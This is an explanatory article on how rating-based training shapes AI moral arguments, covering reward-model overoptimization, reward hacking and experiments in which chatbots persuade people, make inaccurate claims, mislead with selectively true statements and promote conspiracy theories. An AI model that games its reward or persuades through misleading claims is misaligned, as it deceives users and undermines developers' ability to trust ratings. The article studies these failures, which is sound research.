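# Persuasive and sound moral arguments in the training of AI systems

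## Validity, soundness and appeal, and how ratings become a training signal

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can argue for or against almost any moral position. Developers shape what it writes partly through ratings. A rater, either a person or another model (also called a judge), compares outputs, and training makes the model produce more of the kind that raters preferred. People may prefer a moral argument because it gives good reasons for its conclusion, or because it is fluent, confident or flattering to what they already think, and training on their preferences rewards both. Whether the model learns to reason better about morality, or only to sound as if it does, depends on how good reasons and these other qualities are related and on how strongly training optimizes for the ratings.

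### What makes an argument good

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* illustrates the difference with this argument: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid, but its premises are false and it is unlikely to convince anyone. An argument's persuasiveness is how far it moves its audience toward its conclusion, whether or not it is sound.

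Moral arguments can be valid and unsound without looking silly. Consider this one:

> What is natural is good.
> Eating meat is natural.
> Therefore, eating meat is good.

If both premises were true, the conclusion would have to be true too. But the first premise is false, since smallpox is also natural. The argument still appeals to many people because the word "natural" sounds like praise even when no reason has been given. A defender might weaken the premise to "what is natural is usually good", which is easier to believe, but then the argument is no longer valid, because meat could be one of the exceptions. "Natural" may also change its meaning between the premises, from "untouched by human design" in one to "typical of our species" in the other. In that case the argument only looks valid, and a rater who reads quickly will miss the shift.

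An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. For example, showing that the appeal to nature fails as a defense of eating meat does not show that eating meat is wrong. A rater who grades an argument by whether she agrees with its conclusion is therefore not grading its soundness. Calling a moral argument sound also assumes that moral premises can be true, which some philosophers deny.

The complaint that skill in persuading is no guide to truth goes back at least to Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, from around 380 BC. Socrates gets Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of rhetoric, to agree that speakers in courts and assemblies create belief about the just and the unjust without giving any knowledge of it. When Gorgias boasts that a good speaker would beat a physician in a public contest for the post of city physician, Socrates infers that an ignorant man can persuade the ignorant better than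 a man who knows. He says that if a cook and a physician competed before a jury of children over who understands food, the physician would starve. Socrates calls the cook's knack flattery because it aims at pleasure without regard for what is best. He holds that rhetoric stands to justice as cookery stands to medicine, and that sophistry, a close relative of rhetoric, is a counterfeit of lawmaking. Gorgias offers a reasonable defense. He has often persuaded his brother's patients to accept treatment they had refused from the physician himself, and he compares rhetoric to boxing, where we blame the boxer who hits his father, not the man who trained him. Persuasion can serve sound arguments as well as hollow ones, but an audience that judges by persuasiveness alone cannot tell them apart.

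Moral sophistry is moral argument shaped to win agreement. It may be sound, but its success does not depend on that.

To grade arguments in bulk, researchers have had to break "good" into parts that a rater can judge. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed theories of argument from Aristotle onward and sorted them under logic, rhetoric and dialectic. Under logic, the rater judges cogency, meaning whether the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient to draw it. Rhetoric is about effectiveness, meaning whether the text would persuade its target audience. The rater considers the author's credibility, the emotional appeal, the clarity and fitness of the style, and the order of presentation. Dialectic is about reasonableness, meaning whether the text helps to settle the issue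 in a way its audience could accept and whether it answers foreseeable objections.

The scheme has fifteen dimensions, including the overall score, and none of them is soundness. For logic, it requires only that a premise be rationally worthy of belief, because its truth is often unclear. It also requires "enough reason" instead of validity, since most everyday arguments support their conclusions without guaranteeing them. These standards are sensible for grading debate posts, but they make even the scheme's most logical rating a judgment about what an audience ought to accept.

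Wachsmuth and colleagues had three annotators score 320 short texts from debate websites on a scale from 1 to 3. Agreement was modest. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the closest pair of annotators reached 0.51 for overall quality, 0.44 for cogency and 0.26 for emotional appeal. Scores for cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81, perhaps because cogent arguments tend to persuade, or perhaps because annotators who found a text convincing therefore scored its logic higher. The effectiveness scores were also the annotators' guesses about how an audience would respond. The study did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Of the 304 texts that all three annotators counted as arguments, only one had a majority score of 3 for rebutting foreseeable objections.

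### From a comparison to a reward

Training on ratings usually starts from comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns a pile of such choices into scores. It gives each answer $i$ a hidden score $s_i$ and sets

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

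Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than another wins 73 percent of their comparisons, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88 percent. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, and it lets the lower-scoring answer win sometimes, so raters need not be consistent.

No rater can read everything the model might write, so developers next train a reward model. This is typically a language model refitted to output a single number, which they adjust until its numbers make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. It can then score answers that nobody has rated. (Developers can also train a reward model to predict some other outcome, such as how far a reader's belief will move.)

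In best-of-n sampling, the simplest way to use the scores, the language model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This leaves the language model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning modifies it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the language model samples answers, the reward model scores them, a penalty discourages drift from the starting model, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. When the raters are human, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

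No one records why the rater chose one response over the other, so a response chosen for its true premise and one chosen for its confident tone look the same in the data.

Mathematics can avoid this problem. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by a stated rule. The result does not depend on tone and can serve directly as the reward, with 1 for a correct proof and 0 for anything else. This works because mathematicians settle the axioms beforehand, so the derivation only has to be valid.

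People in a moral dispute usually disagree about the premises. Someone could translate a moral argument into a formal language and have a program check its validity, but the toaster argument would pass that check. So would an argument for any conclusion, if its author added the premise that the conclusion is true whenever the other premises are. The translation also takes judgment, as the two senses of "natural" show. With no adequate checker, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a model on ratings of argument quality.

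### The Goodhart effect in numbers

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Optimizing a measure weakens its link to what it stands for, which is called the Goodhart effect. Even so, training on ratings need not make moral arguments worse, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose an argument's rating is the sum of its quality $q$, which is how close it is to being sound, and its appeal $a$, which is everything else about it that pleases the rater. Suppose also that $q$ and $a$ are jointly normal with mean zero across the arguments a model writes. We take $n$ of these arguments and keep the one with the highest rating.

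On average the winner's rating is $\text{sd}(\text{rating}) \times m_n$, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. This number grows slowly: 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and about 1.77 for sixteen. (*Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the exact integral.) To find how much of the winner's rating is quality, multiply by the covariance of quality and rating and divide by the variance of the rating. Since the rating is $q + a$, that covariance is $\text{var}(q) + \text{cov}(q,a)$, and the average gain in quality comes to

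$$\frac{\text{var}(q) + \text{cov}(q,a)}{\text{sd}(\text{rating})} \times m_n.$$

If quality and appeal are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, the rating, which is their sum, has a standard deviation of 1.41. Picking the highest-rated of sixteen arguments then raises quality by 1.77/1.41, or about 1.25, and raises appeal by the same amount. The rating rises by 2.5, twice the real improvement in quality.

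Now suppose the standard deviation of appeal is twice that of quality, and the two have a correlation of −0.6. Their covariance is −1.2 and the variance of the rating is 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6, so its standard deviation is 1.61. The gain in quality is (1 − 1.2)/1.61 × 1.77, or about −0.22. On average, the winning argument is slightly worse than one picked at random, but its rating is 2.85 higher.

| Spread of appeal (quality = 1) | Correlation | Change in quality, best of 16 | Change in appeal |
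|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| 1 | −0.6 | +0.79 | +0.79 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.79 | +3.16 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | +3.06 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.22 | +3.07 |

Optimization lowers quality only if the correlation between appeal and quality is more negative than −sd(q)/sd(a). When appeal varies twice as much as quality, that threshold is −0.5. When the two vary equally, the threshold is −1, and no correlation can be lower. Appeal that is unrelated to soundness wastes much of the optimization, as the third row shows, but does not lower quality. A correlation negative enough to do so would require something like raters marking down the qualifications that accurate arguments tend to need. These figures are illustrative and are not evidence of how real raters behave.

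*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an even simpler example of a harmless error. A reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount still picks the same winners as a perfect one.

The central ratio in the formula does not depend on assuming bell curves, at least for gentle optimization. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, proved under mild conditions that the initial gain in human-judged quality is proportional to the covariance of quality and score, divided by the standard deviation of the score. A second term bends the curve as optimization continues. They estimated both terms from items that several people had rated, and the two together predicted the gain on other items better than the first term alone. In principle, a developer could use this method to find out beforehand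 whether a given reward is safe to optimize. But the method measures quality by human ratings, so if all the raters of a set of moral arguments fall for the same appeal, the forecast will still look good.

### When more optimization makes things worse

In the normal model, quality moves in one direction however large n becomes, but experiments with reward models have shown a less simple pattern. The classic study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on this "gold" model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimized against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. It first rose and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

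They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is roughly $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that the gold score under best-of-n follows

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

which peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and drops below its starting point beyond $d = \alpha/\beta$. Having fitted the curve on values of n up to 1,000, they checked it successfully at 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their scores withstood more optimization.

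Gao and colleagues make the same argument as the first row of the table. If the score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, quality keeps rising with the score, so such noise cannot produce the fall in quality. They attribute the fall mainly to optimization reaching answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model keeps rewarding length past the point where length helps.

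*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a toy case to show how a reward that looks good on average can do this. A model gives each of two ordinary answers 49 percent of the time, and the better one gets the higher reward. The remaining 2 percent of the time, it gives a poor answer that triggers a flaw in the reward and scores highest of all. Reward and quality are positively correlated over the model's ordinary output. Best-of-4 returns the better ordinary answer 86 percent of the time, up from 49, but best-of-100 returns the poor one 87 percent of the time, because it wins whenever it appears. The condition from the normal model therefore needs tightening so that it applies to how appeal and quality are related among the arguments that optimization reaches, which may be rare in an ordinary sample.

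In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, for best-of-n and a family of similar methods under certain regularity conditions, true quality can take four courses as optimization increases: rising throughout, rising and then falling, falling throughout, or falling and then recovering.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of the gold-model experiment to see how the height of the peak depends on the amount of rating data. They used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the human and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is only 1.4 times as large at 300,000 comparisons as at 600. They liken the process to picking the largest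 of several draws from a normal distribution using noisy comparisons. More data allows more optimization before the score becomes misleading, but the returns shrink quickly.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an experiment on legal reasoning, which is closer to argument. A model trained on a proxy reward lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 test examples. It got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4. Its answers also grew by 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon. The researchers could detect the loss because the examples had known answers, which moral arguments lack. A grader judging only by how the text looked might well have called the training a success.

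The gold-model experiments measure how closely a reward model matches the rater it imitates. Developers can improve the match by retraining the reward model on fresh ratings, although *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that each round helps less than the last. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their setup leaves out is the difference between what raters choose and what they mean to reward, since labelers may pick options that only appear to match their intent. With moral arguments, raters may choose an appealing argument when they mean to reward a sound one, and more ratings from the same raters will not correct this.

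## What makes chatbots persuasive on political questions, and what it does to accuracy

The effects of selecting a model's words for their persuasiveness are clearest on political questions, because political arguments contain many factual claims. Researchers can therefore measure both how much a conversation changes people's views and how many of the chatbot's claims were true.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for up to ten turns with a chatbot instructed to change their mind in a set direction, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared these final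 ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In the average condition, the chatbots moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points, and a typical conversation took nine minutes. A month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

To measure accuracy, the researchers had another model, which could search the web, rate 466,769 of the chatbots' factual claims from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81 percent did. On a sample of claims, the model's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

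Accuracy in this sense is only part of soundness. A chatbot arguing for more foreign aid could get every figure right and still rely on a false premise about what rich countries owe poor ones, and the fact-checking would not have caught it.

### A reward model that predicts changed minds

Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations with known outcomes, creating a reward model that predicts from a conversation so far how much the listener's opinion will change. They then used best-of-n sampling, with the reward model choosing among 12 candidate replies that the persuading model wrote at each turn (20 in a later experiment).

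The method raised the persuasive effect of two of Meta's openly available Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion, by an average of 2.32 points and lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.22 points. The smaller model's effect on opinion rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

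On commercial models the gain was only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, so the reward model has fewer distinct options to choose from. That fits how best-of-n selection works, since the gain is smaller when the candidates' scores are closer together.

The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This made the models' claims 4.89 points more accurate but did not make the models detectably more persuasive. Training on persuasive conversations therefore does not by itself make a model less accurate. The loss of accuracy came from selecting replies by how persuasive they were predicted to be.

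A loss of 2.22 points is small, but it came from only a small amount of optimization. The reward model chose among twelve replies to the same prompt, and the researchers expect it would have done better if it could have chosen among replies to prompts with different strategies. Reinforcement learning, which other researchers have since applied to persuasion, can also move a model much further from its starting point than choosing among twelve replies does.

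### The number of claims matters most

Each chatbot received one of eight sets of instructions at random. The plainest, "Be as persuasive as you can", moved opinion by 8.34 points. Instructions to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it most, by 10.60 points. Moral reframing, which means presenting a position in terms of values that the listener already holds, did significantly worse than the plain instruction. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks open questions and listens without judging, also did worse. Both techniques have worked well for human persuaders in earlier research. Their weaker results here may partly reflect the issues discussed, since questions about housing or taxation give a persuader many facts to use. Other experiments have found that chatbots can shift moral judgments, so these results do not mean that chatbots are poor at moral persuasion.

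Information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, best explained the differences between conditions. Prompts that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, with an average correlation of 0.76, although the uncertainty interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change. Across all the randomized conditions, information density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. By comparison, telling the model about the participant's views and background added only 0.43 points, and using ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training added about 1.6.

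Information density cannot be the whole explanation, though. With the reward model, the Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would add about 0.35 points of persuasion, but the actual gain was 2.32. The rate comes from comparing prompts, so it may not apply exactly here, but the reward model probably also favored something else, such as particular claims or ways of phrasing them.

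Other experiments also raise doubts that sheer volume makes a chatbot persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026) tests what a chatbot needs to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Forbidding it to use evidence or reasoned counterargument weakened the effect. Telling it to be as brief as possible roughly halved the length of its replies but made no clear difference to the effect. Dropping the instruction to persuade also made no clear difference, as long as the chatbot still supplied relevant facts and counterarguments. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes research in which customized messages and long conversations did no better than a single basic argument. That conflicts with Hackenburg and colleagues, who found conversation 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. All the approaches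 that work include facts, but it is less settled how many facts a chatbot needs.

### Why accuracy falls

Other changes that made chatbots more persuasive reduced accuracy by more than the reward model's 2.22 points. OpenAI's August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o were about equal in scale but differed in their later training. The newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. The instruction to use high-quality facts and evidence had a similar effect. Under it, 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. The model made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, so it may have run out of facts it could state accurately.

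Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated what a chatbot would achieve with the most persuasive combination of model, prompt, personalization and training. It would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who started out opposed. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent would be inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0 percent in the average condition. That works out to roughly 15 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones per conversation, instead of 5 and 1. Counting only the accurate claims would therefore make the optimized chatbot look more informative.

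The researchers tested whether false claims make the chatbot more persuasive by telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, while persuasion fell by 0.73 points, a change within the range of chance. Across all their conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They conclude that inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it.

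The fabrication test was weak because the instruction to lie added only 2.5 points of inaccuracy. If its conclusion is still right, training for persuasion would reward making more claims, whether or not they are true, and accuracy would fall because true claims are harder to find than claims in general. This would be easier to fix than a reward for lying, because a developer could penalize false claims without making the chatbot much less persuasive.

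Accuracy can also suffer more on one side of a question than the other. In related experiments on elections, chatbots arguing for right-leaning positions were more prone to misinformation than those arguing for left-leaning ones, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In the article, computational social scientist Lisa Argyle calls such persuasive fabrications a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic government.

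### Against champion debaters and professional canvassers

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an early comparison of chatbots with human persuaders, in an experiment on immigration policy with 5,198 participants. Both changed participants' attitudes, with no detectable difference between them either immediately or five weeks later.

Newer models are more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with progressively stronger human persuaders. Participants exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes about one of ten British policy questions, without being told whether the persuader was human. All the models were instructed to argue with information. They moved opinion by about 13 points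 relative to a non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Preparation and rewards | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | No preparation; £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations; prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice; £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
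| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research; prizes up to £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. After the coaching, they made about 50% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. They were still 4.1 points less persuasive than the AI in the same experiment.

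In the first experiment, the debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each one, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6. Halving the length of replies did no harm in *Just the Facts*, probably because that was a milder restriction than this one, which cut more than four fifths of the AI's words and made participants wait for its replies.

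The restriction changed length, speed and number of claims at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. The evidence for the number of claims comes from a comparison of 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The average number of claims predicted 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims predicted only 75 percent. If listeners had been discounting false claims, the number of accurate ones should have been the better predictor. Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up, and the answers had almost no relation to how many inaccurate claims the partner had made (a correlation of 0.05).

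Participants also scored the strength of their partner's arguments on a 100-point scale, and slowing the AI lowered its score by about 12 points. Some of that drop is reasonable, because more evidence can make a better case. But the participants could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so a reward model fitted to their scores would learn to reward both.

AI outperformed humans at raising money as well as at changing opinions. In the last experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for the same charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The stakes were low, and the AI had instructions to describe what donations achieve, a strategy chosen because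 it had worked before.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. But raters usually give their ratings within minutes of reading, when the effect is largest.

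### Does truth have an advantage?

Optimists about persuasive AI can accept nearly all of this. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford calls the findings good news for human rationality, because they show that people are persuaded by evidence and argument rather than tricks. If people respond to good arguments, and true positions have more of them, then training a model to persuade should favor the truth over time.

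The theory behind this comes largely from the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that reasoning evolved for use in discussion. In their view, people are lazy and biased when they reason to support what they already think, but much better at judging the reasons others give them. Listeners who accepted any argument would have been easy to exploit, and speakers whom nobody believed would have had no reason to keep arguing, so selective trust served both. Part of their evidence comes from a logic puzzle that only about one person in ten solves alone. Groups do far better, because once one member explains the right answer, the others usually recognize it.

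The puzzle has an answer that anyone can check on the spot. A claim about the effect of immigration on wages does not, and a listener who wanted to check 37 such claims would need days. Mercier and Sperber's listeners also argue back, and people seem to do less of this with machines. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which a language model wrote the replies for everyone, but some participants believed they were talking with a person. Those who believed they were talking with an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in trying to persuade something whose opinions they took to be fixed. (This cannot explain AI's lead over the debaters, since there the participants did not know which they were talking to.)

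A direct test needs a chatbot that argues equally hard for true and false conclusions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. A fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The first experiment used GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, the second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with an added instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

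| GPT-4o version | False claims when promoting the theory | False claims when debunking it | Rise in belief after promotion | Fall in belief after debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 11.8% | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 22.8% | 4.5% | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 5.9% | 4.0% | 4.6 | 11.0 |

In the first two rows, truth has no advantage on average, though debunking produced more of the very large changes. With the safeguards removed, 16 percent of participants moved by 40 points or more after debunking, against 7 percent after promotion. But participants rated the arguments *for* the conspiracy theories as stronger, 4.11 to 3.84 on a five-point scale, and said they had learned more from them. Costello and colleagues point out that people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so only the debunking chatbot was contradicting them. That is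 a fair explanation, and it would apply equally to a rater who half believes something false.

Instructing the model to be accurate cut the rise in belief by roughly two thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. This was partly because the model did not promote the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often ended up arguing against it once it began to lay out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it had to use true statements, and it had 64 percent of the standard model's effect.

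This seems to conflict with the fabrication test, in which lies did not make the arguments more persuasive. The difference may be how much true evidence is available. Someone defending almost any ordinary policy can find plenty of real evidence and doesn't need to invent more. Someone arguing that the government controls people with aircraft trails has very little, so a ban on falsehood takes away most of their material. If so, accuracy requirements will restrain a model most when it argues for a factual conclusion that has hardly any evidence behind it. They will restrain it less in disputes about values, because both sides can use the same true facts.

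The 64 percent that survived is a problem even in factual disputes. Costello and colleagues describe it as paltering, which means misleading people with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out context. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promotion still raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. Such an argument is invalid even if all its premises are true, so checking each claim separately won't reveal the flaw.

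A fourth experiment repeated the comparison with newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points. When told to promote a theory, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5 percent of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. The human audience was the same throughout, so whether truth had an advantage depended on the model.

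Two findings about the audience are more encouraging. Immediately after the chatbot promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted in a second conversation. Belief in the theory fell below its starting level, though the announcement may have caused part of the drop. People were also more careful in public than in private. When asked to write a social media post, they became much less willing to share support for the theory after debunking and only slightly more willing after promotion, even where the two had changed their beliefs about equally. Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry about their reputation if they spread something false. A rater choosing between two answers usually doesn't face that risk.

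### Persuasion outside the survey

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that turning this ability into real influence may be much harder. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if the results carried over outside experiments, we should be able to see the effects, because every political campaign and intelligence agency now has access to models that can out-argue the best humans. Tadepalli writes that there is no evidence of such effects.

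*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) provides the first good experimental evidence for this objection. Kalla gave 3,160 participants a chatbot to use over eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot. A third had an ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation of the kind used in survey experiments.

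Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through a debate.

The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, which came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. The result is still strong, and it shows what chatbots are likely to do to voters better than any survey can. It also confirms the survey findings for open conversations, since the open conversation had a large effect on people from the same pool. The quiet condition presumably had less effect because people paid little attention to it. Most people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, and a passing remark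 is easy to ignore.

Raters are probably in a different position from ordinary users, though Kalla did not study them. Developers pay raters to read whole answers and compare them, which is much closer to the survey than to eight weeks of ordinary use. Raters may hurry, but they cannot change the subject as users can. The weak field result therefore does not settle whether training on ratings rewards arguments that persuade without being sound. This could happen even if raters never change their minds, as long as the answer with more claims looks to them like the stronger argument, as it did to the people who talked with the unrestricted AI.

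## Chatbots that move people toward opposite moral views

The facts in a moral dilemma, such as a runaway trolley that will kill five people, are part of the story, so the fact-checking that exposed false claims in the political conversations is of little use. Researchers can still have one model argue for opposite moral positions and measure how much each version changes people's views. Two experiments from April 2026 did this.

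### One model, two moral theories

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from GPT-4o. They gave one the principles of deontology, which says morality means following rules such as the rule against killing. They gave the other the principles of utilitarianism, which says the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

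In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later they judged the same dilemmas again after discussing each one with a chatbot. Each person was randomly assigned to one of the two chatbots. They averaged two or three exchanges per dilemma. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone once more.

Someone who accepts a harm for the sake of a greater good more often than before may care more about outcomes, or may mind causing harm less. Counting how often people accept such harms doesn't separate the two, so Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation, a method from memory research that *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) applied to moral dilemmas.

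The method needs two kinds of dilemma. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) illustrates them with a driver who cannot brake in time to avoid a mother carrying her child. In the incongruent version, the driver can save them only by swerving into an old woman, which utilitarianism favors and deontology forbids. In the congruent version, the driver would have to swerve into a group of children, which both theories reject.

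The method then assumes that a person judges by outcomes with probability $U$. When they don't, they reject the harm simply because it is a harm with probability $D$, and otherwise they accept it. This gives

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{congruent}) = U + (1-U)D$$

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{incongruent}) = (1-U)D.$$

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves $U$, the utilitarian inclination. Dividing the second line by $1-U$ gives $D$, the deontological inclination.

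Suppose two people each reject the harm in five of ten incongruent dilemmas. The first also rejects it in nine of ten congruent dilemmas, and the second in only six. The simple count gives them the same score. Process dissociation gives the first a $U$ of 0.4 and a $D$ of 0.83, and the second a $U$ of 0.1 and a $D$ of 0.56.

Some evidence suggests that the two numbers measure different things. Conway and Gawronski found that a distracting mental task lowered people's $U$ without changing $D$, while increasing their empathy raised $D$ without changing $U$. But Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020), in *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, found the scores too unreliable to compare individuals. They also point out that $D$ depends on $U$, because the formula for $D$ contains $U$, and that random answers produce some of the correlations earlier researchers had taken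 as support for the method. Lyu and colleagues compared groups, however, and errors in individual scores tend to cancel in group averages.

Here are the group averages, on a standardized scale where 0 is the mean over all participants and sessions:

| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | With the chatbot | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontologist | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontologist | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
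| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised participants' inclination toward the moral view it argued from and had no significant effect on their inclination toward the other. The effects were large for discussions of a few exchanges per dilemma. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, and two weeks later they differed by 0.53 and 0.73.

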